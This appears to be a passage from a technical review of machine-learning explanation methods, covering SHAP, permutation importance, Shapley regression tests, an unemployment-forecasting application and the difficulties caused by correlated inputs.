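### The properties behind the formula

Joseph lists five properties of Shapley's rule, including these four. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. An input that never changes the prediction gets zero. Two inputs that contribute equally to every set of other inputs get equal attributions (symmetry). The attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the models' attributions (linearity), so an analyst can explain a forest tree by tree.

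The remaining property, consistency, requires that an input's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every set of other inputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how a plausible earlier method can violate it. In the paper's example, model A assigns a risk score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10. The earlier method follows a patient's path down the tree and credits the input used at each split with the change in the average score. The tree for model A splits on fever first, so a patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough. The tree for model B splits on cough first, so the cough gets only 25, although it matters more in model B. SHAP averages over both orders,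 so the cough's attribution rises from 30 in model A to 35 in model B.

Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, give nothing to missing inputs, are consistent, and treat interchangeable inputs equally (symmetry). Lundberg and Lee present the first three properties as sufficient and symmetry as redundant. However, a rule that always adds debt before unemployment also has those three properties, and it would attribute 15 points to each.

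Some evidence also suggests that people find the rule natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is the split SHAP gives. This supports SHAP as a convention for sharing credit in a very simple case, but the study did not test whether SHAP values help people understand a complicated model.

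### Filling in absent inputs

The properties determine how to divide the expected predictions $v(S)$ among the inputs, but not how to compute them. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to put something in its place. The calculation above kept the borrower's own debt and averaged over the employment status of all borrowers. In general,

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_S,\, z_{i,\bar S}\big),$$

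where $x_S$ holds the borrower's own values for the inputs in $S$, and $z_{i,\bar S}$ holds background person $i$'s values for the rest. This produces marginal Shapley values. When $S$ contains one input, $v(S)$ is the height of the partial dependence curve at the borrower's value, which is why 45% and 40% appear in both calculations.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional Shapley values, which draw the absent inputs from their distribution given the known ones, and then assume independence to simplify the calculation. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent. A faster shortcut sets each absent input to its average, but this is exact only for linear models. In the example, it would predict risk with unemployment set to one half, a value no real person has.

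An older technique, Shapley regression values, fits a separate model to every subset of the inputs, so it doesn't have to fill in values for the omitted ones. Its attributions therefore describe this family of models rather than the one the lender uses.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as one input. Forecasting models often include many past values of the same series, such as the interest rate in each of the last twelve months. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes a variant called Vector SHAP that treats the whole history of a series as one input. This requires less computation and shows how much interest rates contributed to the forecast, which economists are more likely to ask about.

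### Computing the values

Each additional input doubles the number of subsets, so two inputs have four subsets and twenty have more than a million. Each subset requires an average over the background sample.

One solution is to sample. The analyst picks a random order of the inputs and a random person from the background sample, then switches that person's inputs to the borrower's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the prediction. Suppose the order is debt then unemployment, and the random person has neither. The prediction starts at 10%, rises to 30% with the debt and then to 60% with the unemployment, so debt gets 20 points in this draw and unemployment gets 30. In another draw, debt might get 0 or 40 points. Debt's average over many draws approaches 17.5, but the standard error after 100 draws is still almost 2 points.

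Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the attributions together by a weighted linear regression. It resembles LIME, but it regresses the expected predictions $v(S)$ on indicators for which inputs are in $S$, and each subset has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression must match the average prediction and the actual one exactly. In the example, the attributions must therefore sum to 30 points. Attributions of 15 for debt and 10 for unemployment would match the expected predictions of 45% and 40%, but they sum to only 25. The best fit splits the missing 5 points equally, giving 17.5 for debt and 12.5 for unemployment. Lundberg and Lee found that this approach needs fewer runs of the model than sampling does to reach the same accuracy.

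Tree models allow an exact calculation. The algorithm follows the borrower's own branch at each split on a known input. If the input is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Friedman had used the same procedure to compute partial dependence. Repeating it for every subset of the $M$ inputs would take time proportional to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees and $L$ is the maximum number of leaves per tree. Lundberg, Erion and Lee's Tree SHAP tracks all the subsets in a single pass, which reduces the time to the order of $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the maximum depth. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs.

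Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimate how much computing time the tree algorithm saves. For kidney disease data covering 10,745 patient visits and 333 inputs, general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce attributions with little sampling noise, and more than three years to measure interactions as well. The tree algorithm's exact values have no sampling noise, but they still depend on how it fills in absent inputs. The software offers a choice between using the branch weights and a version that enforces independence.

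### From single predictions to a ranking

SHAP produces a separate set of attributions for every borrower. In the loan example they are, in percentage points:

| Borrower | Prediction | Debt | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and unemployed | 60% | +17.5 | +12.5 |
| High debt only | 30% | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| Unemployed only | 20% | −17.5 | +7.5 |
| Neither | 10% | −12.5 | −7.5 |

The average attribution to each input is zero, because positive and negative values cancel. To rank the inputs, analysts drop the signs first:

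$$\text{importance of input } j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|.$$

This gives 15 points for debt and 10 for unemployment. The ranking may not fit an individual case. In an example from García-García and colleagues, interest rates matter most to a model's predictions of mortgage default overall, but an unusually high debt-to-income ratio explains its prediction for one client.

Permutation importance also ranks debt first, but by a ratio of 2 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, partly because squaring the errors magnifies the difference. More importantly, permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each input, while the SHAP ranking does not use outcomes and measures only how much each input moves the predictions. If a model has picked up noise from an irrelevant input, its predictions vary with that input and the average size of the input's SHAP values is above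 zero. Shuffling that input in a large test set would leave the error about the same, provided the input is unrelated to the others.

Tree software often also ranks inputs by how often the trees split on them or by how much those splits reduce the loss. Lundberg and colleagues show that both rankings can mislead. In model B, cough has a larger effect than fever, but only permutation importance and the average size of the SHAP values rank it higher.

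### What the sign of a SHAP value means

Linear models show most clearly how a SHAP value differs from a regression coefficient. Let $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ with independent inputs. When only the inputs in $S$ are known, the others contribute their averages:

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j\, \mathbb{E}[x_j].$$

Adding input $i$ replaces $\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ with $\beta_i x_i$ and changes nothing else. The difference is the same for every $S$, so averaging over the orders has no effect, and

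$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big).$$

The base value, to which the attributions are added, is the average prediction. (Lundberg and Lee print the intercept $\beta_0$ instead, but the attributions then generally fail to add up to the prediction.)

The school-grade regression of Freiesleben and colleagues already has this form: $10.46 + 0.77 \times (\text{Portuguese grade} - 12.55)$. The coefficient is $0.77$ for every pupil, but a pupil with 15 in Portuguese has a SHAP value of about $+1.9$ and a pupil with 10 has a value of about $-2.0$. The second value is negative because a Portuguese grade of 10 puts the predicted mathematics grade below average, not because better Portuguese lowers the prediction. Similarly, if a model predicts less default at higher incomes, a low-income applicant gets a positive SHAP value for income.

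The sign of a SHAP value depends on the sign of the coefficient and on whether the person is above or below the average. Its size depends on the size of the coefficient and on how far the person is from the average, so a pupil with exactly the average grade gets a value of zero however large the coefficient is.

Joseph's decomposition of a linear model uses the terms $\beta_i x_i$ and leaves the intercept as the base. For the pupil with 10 in Portuguese, this gives a base of 0.8 and an attribution of $+7.7$, instead of a base of 10.46 and an attribution of $-2.0$. Both add up to a predicted grade of 8.5. A reader therefore needs the base value to interpret even the sign of an attribution.

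An analyst can recover the direction of the relationship by plotting many people's SHAP values against their values of the input. In a linear model with independent inputs, the points lie on a line with slope $\beta_i$. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* suggests dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its mean, which gives the coefficient exactly in this case ($-1.96 / -2.55 = 0.77$). The division is undefined for people at the mean, where the distance is zero. When inputs interact, the result also no longer matches the change in an individual borrower's prediction. For the unemployed borrower with high debt, it gives $17.5/0.5 = 35$ points, but removing the debt would lower the prediction by 40.

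### Independent inputs and additive effects

The four methods agree much more closely if the inputs are independent and the model is additive:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

The curves $f_j$ need not be straight. The partial dependence plot for input $j$ is $f_j$ shifted up or down by a constant. By the same argument as for linear models, the SHAP value is $\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(x_j)]$, which is the height of the partial dependence curve at the person's value minus the average prediction. A narrow LIME surrogate without grouping or penalties approximates the slope of $f_j$ near the case. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) prove in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* that the permutation importance of input $j$, measured with squared errors, is $2\,\text{Var}[f_j(x_j)]$ if $f$ is the true average relationship.

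The loan model would be additive if its predicted risk for a borrower with high debt and no job were 40% instead of 60%. High debt would then add 20 percentage points to any borrower's predicted risk, and unemployment would add 10.

| Method | Original model (debt, unemployment) | Additive model (debt, unemployment) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in partial dependence | 30, 20 | 20, 10 |
| Slopes of the linear surrogate | from 30, 20 to 40, 30, depending on the width | 20, 10 at any width |
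| SHAP for the borrower with both | 17.5, 12.5 | 10, 5 |
| Rise in mean squared error | 500, 250 | 200, 50 |

In the additive model, every figure follows from the 20 and the 10. The SHAP values are half as large because half of the borrowers have each characteristic, and the permutation figures are half the squares of those two numbers. An analyst who knows the partial dependence curves and the distribution of the inputs can calculate the other results without running the model again. But the analyst can't recover the curves from permutation importance, which reduces each one to its variance. Debt can have the same importance whether predicted risk rises or falls steadily with it.

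Different kinds of model can also produce the same ranking under these conditions. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) simulates data from a linear relationship and compares the permutation rankings of random forests, neural networks and linear regressions, each fitted to 2,000 observations. When the inputs were independent, all three ranked them in the same order on average, and inputs with equal coefficients tied.

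## Can a model's explanations be tested like regression coefficients?

A ranking of inputs by SHAP value or permutation importance doesn't show how much of the ranking is due to chance. A regression table gives some indication, because it reports a standard error for each coefficient. Joseph, working at the Bank of England, proposed a way to produce a similar table for any black-box model. This work is probably the strongest case that post-hoc explanations can restore what economists lose when they give up regression.

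### The Shapley regression

The analyst fits the black box on a training set and then computes the Shapley values of its predictions for a separate test set. Each test case now has one attribution per input. In the last step, the analyst runs an ordinary linear regression of the actual outcomes on these attributions:

$$y_i = \phi_0 + \sum_{k} \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_k(x_i)$ is the attribution to input $k$ in case $i$, $\phi_0$ is the base value and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error term. The base value and the attributions add up to the model's prediction, so setting every $\beta_k$ to 1 reproduces it. An estimate of $\beta_k$ other than 1 means scaling that input's attributions up or down would have matched the outcomes better.

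In the school-grade regression, the attribution to a pupil's Portuguese grade is 0.77 times the grade's distance from the average. Suppose that in a new group of pupils, each extra point in Portuguese goes with only 0.385 extra points in mathematics. The Shapley regression would give $\beta = 0.5$, because the model overstates the relationship by a factor of two. A coefficient above 1 means the model understates the relationship. A coefficient of zero means the attributions are unrelated to the outcomes, as happens when a model has fitted noise. Joseph argues that 0 and 1 are the only possible true values, because as the training data grow, the coefficient approaches 1 if the input carries information about the outcome and 0 if it doesn't.

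The test is one-sided, with null hypothesis $\beta_k \le 0$, because an attribution already includes the direction of the relationship. Only a clearly positive coefficient counts as significant. For example, if low income raises applicants' predicted risk, $\beta_k$ is positive when low earners do default more often. A negative $\beta_k$ means that outcomes moved against the model's attributions.

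If the model is a least-squares linear regression instead of a black box, every $\beta_k$ equals 1 on the data used to fit the model, and the Shapley regression reproduces the original model. Ordinary regression is therefore a special case of the method.

### How much data the test needs

The attributions in a Shapley regression are estimates that contain the black-box model's errors, even when the analyst computes them on a separate test set.

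The sampling error in $\beta$ shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases. The model's error shrinks in proportion to $m_{\text{train}}^{-\xi}$, where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training cases and $\xi$ is the convergence rate. A correctly specified regression has a rate of 1/2, and flexible models are usually slower. If the test set is too large, the confidence interval becomes very narrow around a coefficient that the model's errors still distort. Joseph therefore limits the test set so that the model's error shrinks at least as fast as the sampling error:

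$$m_{\text{test}} \le m_{\text{train}}^{2\xi}$$

At a rate of 1/4, 10,000 training cases allow only about 100 test cases. That rate is realistic, since in simulated data Joseph measured rates of 0.25 for random forests, 0.28 for neural networks and 0.33 for support vector machines, which predict from a case's similarity to selected training cases.

Cross-fitting uses all the data. With 10,100 cases, the analyst would form 101 groups of 100, fit the model on all but one group, run the test on the remaining group, and repeat until every group has been the test set. The reported coefficient and the ends of its confidence interval are medians over the 101 rounds. This lowers the confidence level, since 95% intervals from the individual rounds give only a 90% interval overall. Cross-fitting can also require a lot of computation. For 13,874 pupils in a Brazilian school experiment, where the random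 forest's convergence rate was only 0.19, the formula required 393 rounds.

The limit on test cases matters when the analyst tests whether $\beta$ equals 1. It doesn't apply to the test against zero, because errors in estimating an attribution have no first-order effect on that test when the input has no real contribution. Joseph calls an attribution "robust" if the confidence interval excludes zero and includes 1, whereas statistical significance requires only that the interval exclude zero.

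Joseph used a simulation to test whether the method distinguishes real contributions from spurious ones. The models' predictions had six components, including interactions, but only three were present in the data-generating process. As the samples grew from 10 to 10,000 cases, the coefficients on those three approached 1, while the confidence intervals for the others largely included zero.

### Share coefficients

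The $\beta$ coefficients don't show how much the model relies on an input, or in which direction. Joseph therefore reports a second number, the Shapley share coefficient:

$$\Gamma_k = \text{sign}_k \times \text{average of } \frac{|\phi_k(x_i)|}{\sum_l |\phi_l(x_i)|}$$

The fraction is the input's share of all the attributions in a case, ignoring their signs. In the loan example, debt's share is 58% for the borrower with high debt and no job (17.5 of 30 points), and 50%, 70% and 62.5% for the other three types. Debt's average share is 60%, which leaves 40% for unemployment. A results table would show +0.60 and +0.40, with asterisks if the Shapley regression found them significant.

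The plus or minus sign comes from a separate linear regression of the outcome on the inputs themselves. The sign of $\beta$ in the Shapley regression doesn't show the direction of the relationship, because a useful attribution gets a positive $\beta$ whether the outcome rises or falls with the input. The black box can't always provide a single sign either, since its predictions may rise with an input over one range and fall over another.

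An analyst can't use a share of 0.60 to recover the partial effect of high debt, which is the 20 or 40 points it adds to a borrower's predicted risk. In a linear model, the share coefficient is the regression coefficient times a positive scaling factor, so an analyst can convert one into the other. A nonlinear model has no single partial effect for the share to represent.

### Forecasting unemployment in the United States

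In *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph (2022) applied the method to monthly American economic data from 1959 to 2019, taken from the FRED-MD database. They forecast the change in the unemployment rate over the coming year. The inputs were the past year's change in unemployment and nine other series, such as industrial production, consumption, share prices and business loans, which they picked by hand to represent different parts of the economy.

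Buckmann and Joseph made 359 monthly forecasts for January 1990 to November 2019. They used only earlier observations for each forecast and refitted most of the models once a year. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points. The first-order autoregression uses only past unemployment, and ridge regression is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

| Model | Whole period | 1990s | 2000 to Aug 2008 | From Sept 2008 |
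|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.718 |
| Support vector regression | 0.565 | 0.470 | 0.489 | 0.709 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.762 |
| First-order autoregression | 0.608 | 0.472 | 0.503 | 0.811 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.497 | 0.481 | 0.886 |

All four machine-learning models beat both benchmarks over the whole period, but most of the gain came after September 2008. Weighted by number of months, the later period accounts for about 80% of gradient boosting's advantage over ridge regression and 70% of its advantage over the autoregression. Before the financial crisis, the models performed similarly.

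Buckmann and Joseph used the Diebold–Mariano test, which estimates whether a difference in forecast errors could be due to chance. Gradient boosting beat ridge regression with a p-value below 0.001 and the autoregression with a p-value of 0.063. But they ran the test with a setting meant for one-month-ahead forecasts, and they warn that this biases the comparison with the autoregression. With the twelve-month setting, the random forest was not significantly better than the autoregression. Gradient boosting's p-value against ridge regression is probably too low as well, because the errors of one-year forecasts made in neighbouring months overlap for every model.

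The advantage held in a more realistic test, in which Buckmann and Joseph repeated the exercise for August 2000 to November 2019 using the figures available at the time, before later revisions. Gradient boosting had an error of 0.63, compared with 0.72 for the autoregression and 0.75 for ridge regression.

The gain may not have required a nonlinear model. When Buckmann and Joseph compressed 97 series into three principal components, ordinary linear regression had an error of 0.54, slightly lower than gradient boosting's 0.56 with the hand-picked inputs. The best machine-learning models had an error of 0.52 on the components. Buckmann and Joseph still prefer the hand-picked inputs, despite slightly larger errors, because those inputs are easier to interpret than the components.

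### What the models had learned

Buckmann and Joseph plotted each input's Shapley values against the input's values to see the shape of the relationship. For these plots, they used models trained on samples from the whole period and explained each month with models that had not been trained on it. The shapes therefore draw on later data that a forecaster would not have had.

Ridge regression fitted a straight line to share prices, with higher prices predicting lower unemployment. The machine-learning models fitted a curve. Large falls in share prices predicted large rises in unemployment, but large gains predicted only slightly lower unemployment. Business loans had a U-shaped relationship with unemployment, with both very low and very high growth in lending predicting a rise.

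The curve for past changes in unemployment was an inverted U. After a very large rise, the models predicted a smaller further increase than after a moderate one. Many months on the downward part of the curve were in recessions, although the models had no recession indicator. Adding one reduced gradient boosting's error only from 0.559 to 0.554, which suggests that the other series already gave the model most of that information.

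The curve was also fairly stable over time. Gradient boosting fitted a similar shape whether its training data ended before 2000, before the crisis or in 2019, though the curve became taller. Past unemployment had almost no role in the ridge regression until after the crisis, when the fitted slope turned upward. According to Buckmann and Joseph, that slope simply reflects the long series of large increases between 2008 and 2010.

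All four machine-learning methods produced similar shapes even though they work very differently, which is good evidence that the shapes aren't a quirk of one algorithm. But the agreement depended on having few inputs, and the methods no longer agreed when Buckmann and Joseph used all 97 series directly.

The Shapley and permutation rankings differed for some variables. For the random forest, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills was more important by permutation than by Shapley share. Permutation importance depends on forecast accuracy, so it changes if a relationship in the test period differs from the one in the training period. Buckmann and Joseph checked in two ways whether this explained the differences. They measured the effect of shuffling on the predictions rather than on the errors, and they repeated the usual calculation with models trained on the whole period. Both changes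 brought the permutation rankings closer to the Shapley rankings.

### The significance table

Buckmann and Joseph then ran Shapley regressions on the 359 forecasts. A p-value near 1 means that the coefficient is clearly negative.

| Input | Boosting: $\beta$ | p-value | Share | Ridge: $\beta$ | p-value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.13 | <0.001 | −0.217 | 2.28 | <0.001 | −0.185 |
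| Share prices (S&P 500) | 0.94 | <0.001 | −0.191 | 0.91 | <0.001 | −0.317 |
| Consumption | 1.10 | <0.001 | −0.177 | 0.97 | 0.012 | −0.173 |
| Past change in unemployment | 1.44 | <0.001 | +0.175 | 9.79 | <0.001 | +0.031 |
| Business loans | 3.09 | <0.001 | −0.066 | 5.62 | 0.006 | −0.035 |
| Treasury bill rate | 4.27 | <0.001 | −0.062 | −6.82 | 1.000 | −0.042 |
| Personal income | −0.39 | 0.682 | +0.040 | −0.66 | 0.870 | +0.138 |
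| Oil price | 0.30 | 0.387 | −0.035 | −2.26 | 0.973 | −0.055 |
| Consumer prices | 0.27 | 0.438 | +0.021 | −4.29 | 0.875 | +0.014 |
| Money supply | −8.47 | 1.000 | −0.016 | −18.55 | 0.994 | −0.009 |

Six inputs are significant for gradient boosting and five for ridge regression. The three inputs with the largest shares in gradient boosting have coefficients close to 1, so the model gave them about the right weight. Business loans and the Treasury bill rate are also significant, but their coefficients of 3.1 and 4.3 suggest that the model gave them far too little weight.

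The share and the test measure different things. Ridge regression gives personal income 14% of its attributions, but those attributions did not help explain later unemployment. A reader who saw only the shares would think income was one of the model's more useful inputs. A single sign can also mislead. The table gives past unemployment a plus sign, but gradient boosting's curve for it rises and then falls.

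The p-values warrant some caution. Each forecast covers twelve months, so neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same months. The 359 forecasts contain only about 30 separate years, with three recessions. Joseph notes that a Shapley regression can use standard errors that allow for dependence over time, but the sample would still contain only three recessions. The training sets are also small. At a convergence rate of 1/4, even 700 months of training data would allow only about 26 test cases for judging whether a coefficient equals 1. There are 359 test cases here, so only the tests against zero avoid this problem.

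Buckmann and Joseph suggest that an expert could use the table to refine the model, for example by removing inputs with negative coefficients or adjusting the period until the coefficients fit better. That may improve the model, but the significance test would then need new data. P-values computed on the same forecasts would be too small, because the expert would have chosen the inputs for doing well on those forecasts.

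### Which uncertainty does the test cover?

The standard error of a regression coefficient describes how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. A test on the Shapley values of a single fitted model captures less of this variation. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which proposes such tests for medical data, notes that they are conditional on the trained model and leave out the uncertainty from training it. Cross-fitting captures some of that uncertainty by refitting the model many times.

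In the unemployment study, Buckmann and Joseph trained ten versions of each model that differed only in the random numbers used in fitting. The neural network's highest and lowest forecasts for the same month differed by 0.27 percentage points on average, almost half its typical error. For gradient boosting, the Shapley shares hardly changed between versions, but the Shapley values for individual months sometimes changed a lot. A central bank could therefore trust the model's overall ranking of variables more than the explanation of one month's forecast, unless the bank averaged over many fits.

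In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) construct confidence intervals for an input's average absolute or squared SHAP value, the summaries that analysts usually plot. The intervals are for the average that an analyst would get from the true relationship, meaning the actual average outcome at every combination of inputs, rather than from the fitted model.

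Suppose the default rates in the loan example are the true ones, so debt's average absolute SHAP value is 15 points. A lender's fitted model might give 12. The interval is meant to cover 15, which describes the borrowers, even though the lender can observe only the model's 12.

Whitehouse and colleagues show that averaging a fitted model's SHAP values and computing a standard error from their spread doesn't give a valid confidence interval, because the model's errors carry over into the average. The interval would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, and even a correctly specified regression's errors don't shrink that fast. Their estimator adds two corrections. One removes the leading error in the estimated SHAP values. The other uses the gaps between actual outcomes and predictions to remove the leading error from the model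 itself.

With the corrections, it is enough for the error in the SHAP values to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, along with similar conditions on the other estimated quantities. Flexible models don't always converge this fast, as the rate of 0.19 for the Brazilian pupils suggests. Absolute values need somewhat faster convergence than squares, because the absolute value function has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace that function with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

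The theory also assumes that the observations are independent, so it can't be applied directly to monthly unemployment data. And because it uses marginal Shapley values, the combinations made by mixing two people's inputs must be possible in the population. If an input is irrelevant, its SHAP values are zero for everyone, so the variance in the formula is also zero and the usual interval is not valid. Setting a minimum width keeps the interval valid but makes it conservative. Whitehouse and colleagues leave to future work general tests of whether an input matters.

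Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, uses conditional Shapley values to construct confidence intervals for each input's share in the variance of the predictions. These shares describe a prediction function and don't use outcomes directly. In 100 simulation runs with 500 observations each, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value in 91% to 96% of runs, depending on the input. The simulated relationship was linear and its inputs were independent, an easy case in which marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same. Gnasso argues that the two versions measure different things when inputs are dependent, so an interval for one can't be used for the other.

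### Reading a significant result

Suppose a forecaster shows a policy committee the row for industrial production. The forecaster can say that, between 1990 and 2019, the amounts the model added to or subtracted from its forecasts because of industrial production tracked later unemployment, after controlling for the attributions to the other inputs. A SHAP plot cannot establish this, but the Shapley regression can because it compares the attributions with outcomes the model had not seen.

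The result doesn't confirm the shape of the relationship. For share prices, ridge regression fits a straight line and gradient boosting fits a curve that flattens out, yet both pass the test with p-values below 0.001 and coefficients close to 1. To pass, the attributions only have to rise and fall with the outcome on the whole, and those from a straight line can do that even if the true relationship is curved. To choose between the shapes, the forecaster would have to compare the models' errors or look at outcomes after large rises in share prices.

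The test also does not show that the committee could lower unemployment by raising industrial production. An input can pass because it is correlated with something else that matters. Buckmann and Joseph say the shapes they found are not causal, and suggest that economists investigate them further with structural models, which make explicit assumptions about how the economy works.

The result also applies only to the range of conditions in the test set. Before the 2008 crisis, a forecaster using ridge regression would have concluded that past unemployment barely helped predict future unemployment. A few years later, the same method gave it a clear upward slope.

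## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated?

The main explanation methods largely agree when inputs are independent and their effects are additive. Economic inputs are rarely independent, and correlation causes three problems. First, some methods run the model on combinations of inputs that no real person could have. Second, there are two ways to fill in an absent input when computing Shapley values, and they no longer give the same answer. Third, many models can predict about equally well while relying on different inputs, so an explanation may depend on which model the analyst happened to fit. A remedy for one of these problems often does not fix the others.

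### People who do not exist

Permutation importance and partial dependence change one input while holding the rest fixed, which can produce impossible combinations when inputs are correlated. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column records men as pregnant as often as women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Marginal Shapley values have the same defect, because they combine some of one person's inputs with the rest of another's. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the case of an input that is the product of two others.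 Similarly, loan files often contain income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, so changing the debt alone makes the ratio wrong.

The model has seen no such cases in training, so nothing in the data determines what it predicts for them. Suppose a lender records each borrower's debt twice, once from the application and once from a credit bureau, and the two records always agree. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two records, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome simply equal $x_1$. Then these two models make the same prediction for every borrower:

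$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = 6x_1 - 5x_2$$

No test set of real borrowers could distinguish $f$ from $g$, but their explanations are very different. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that an input's marginal Shapley value in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, even when inputs are correlated. For a borrower with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the attributions are therefore 1 and 0 under $f$, and 6 and −5 under $g$. Partial dependence on the bureau's record is flat under $f$ and falls steeply under $g$. Shuffling the application's record raises the mean squared error by 2 under $f$ and by 72 under $g$, although the variance of the outcome is only 1.

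All of these figures describe $g$ accurately. If the two records ever differed, its predictions would change as the figures indicate. But the data never constrained this part of the function, and someone who read the −5 as evidence that borrowers with more debt default less would be wrong about every borrower in the file.

Few fitting procedures would choose $g$, since any penalty on large coefficients rules it out, but flexible models do something similar, if milder. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended only on $x_1$, with an irrelevant $x_2$ whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.9, and fitted random forests to samples of 200 points. The forests predicted well where there were data. But almost no cases had a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, and in that empty corner each tree predicted an average from one of the two populated corners nearby, so the forest's prediction there depended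 on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many cases into the empty corners, which makes $x_2$ look important. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions away from the data that varied widely from one fitted network to the next.

This paper is the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, in which linear regressions, random forests and neural networks gave similar permutation-importance rankings when the inputs were independent. When Hooker and Mentch raised the correlation between two of the ten inputs to 0.9, the forests and networks ranked that pair above three other inputs with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. The linear regressions kept the correct order because, as Hooker and Mentch prove, an input's expected permutation importance in a least-squares regression is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance,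 whatever the correlations. The misranking occurs when inputs are correlated and the model is flexible enough to make erratic predictions where it has no data.

A model's builder can also exploit this weakness to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

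### Two ways to fill in an absent input

The obvious response is to use only realistic cases, which is what conditional Shapley values do. But this also changes what an attribution means.

Take the model $f(x) = x_1$ again, and now let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. The case to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. When $x_1$ is known, the expected prediction is 1 under either approach, because the model ignores $x_2$. The approaches differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is absent. The marginal version averages $x_1$ over everyone and gets 0. The conditional version averages it over people with $x_2 = 1$ and gets 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives

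$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.4$$

Both pairs add up to 1. The conditional version gives 40% of the credit to an input that the model does not use. (*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) works out both versions for any linear model with two inputs, along with variants that require assumptions about what causes what.)

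The result is stranger for someone with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. The prediction is 0, exactly average, and both marginal values are zero, but the conditional values are −0.4 for $x_1$ and +0.4 for $x_2$. An observer who learned $x_2$ first would expect a high $x_1$, and therefore a high prediction, then lower that expectation on learning that $x_1$ is average. The conditional values describe what an observer learns about the prediction from each input, but not how the model computed it.

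Researchers have argued about this choice for years. Papers often call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational", although the only intervention is on the model's inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, Janzing and co-authors favour the marginal version and object that the conditional one credits inputs the model doesn't use. Aas and co-authors use the conditional version and have developed ways to estimate the distributions it needs, while other supporters of that version object that the marginal one relies on impossible cases. Kumar and colleagues accept both objections and conclude that there is no good option. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and, contrary to Chen's account, lists Aas on the marginal side.

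Chen and colleagues think the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model", for learning how a model behaves, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", for learning about the world. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

For the model half, they fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set the inputs to their averages one at a time, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a logistic regression, setting an input to its average lowers the log odds of default by exactly that input's marginal Shapley value. The experiment confirms what the marginal version computes, but it is not independent evidence that applicants would find that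 version more useful, especially since real applicants may be unable to change one input without changing others.

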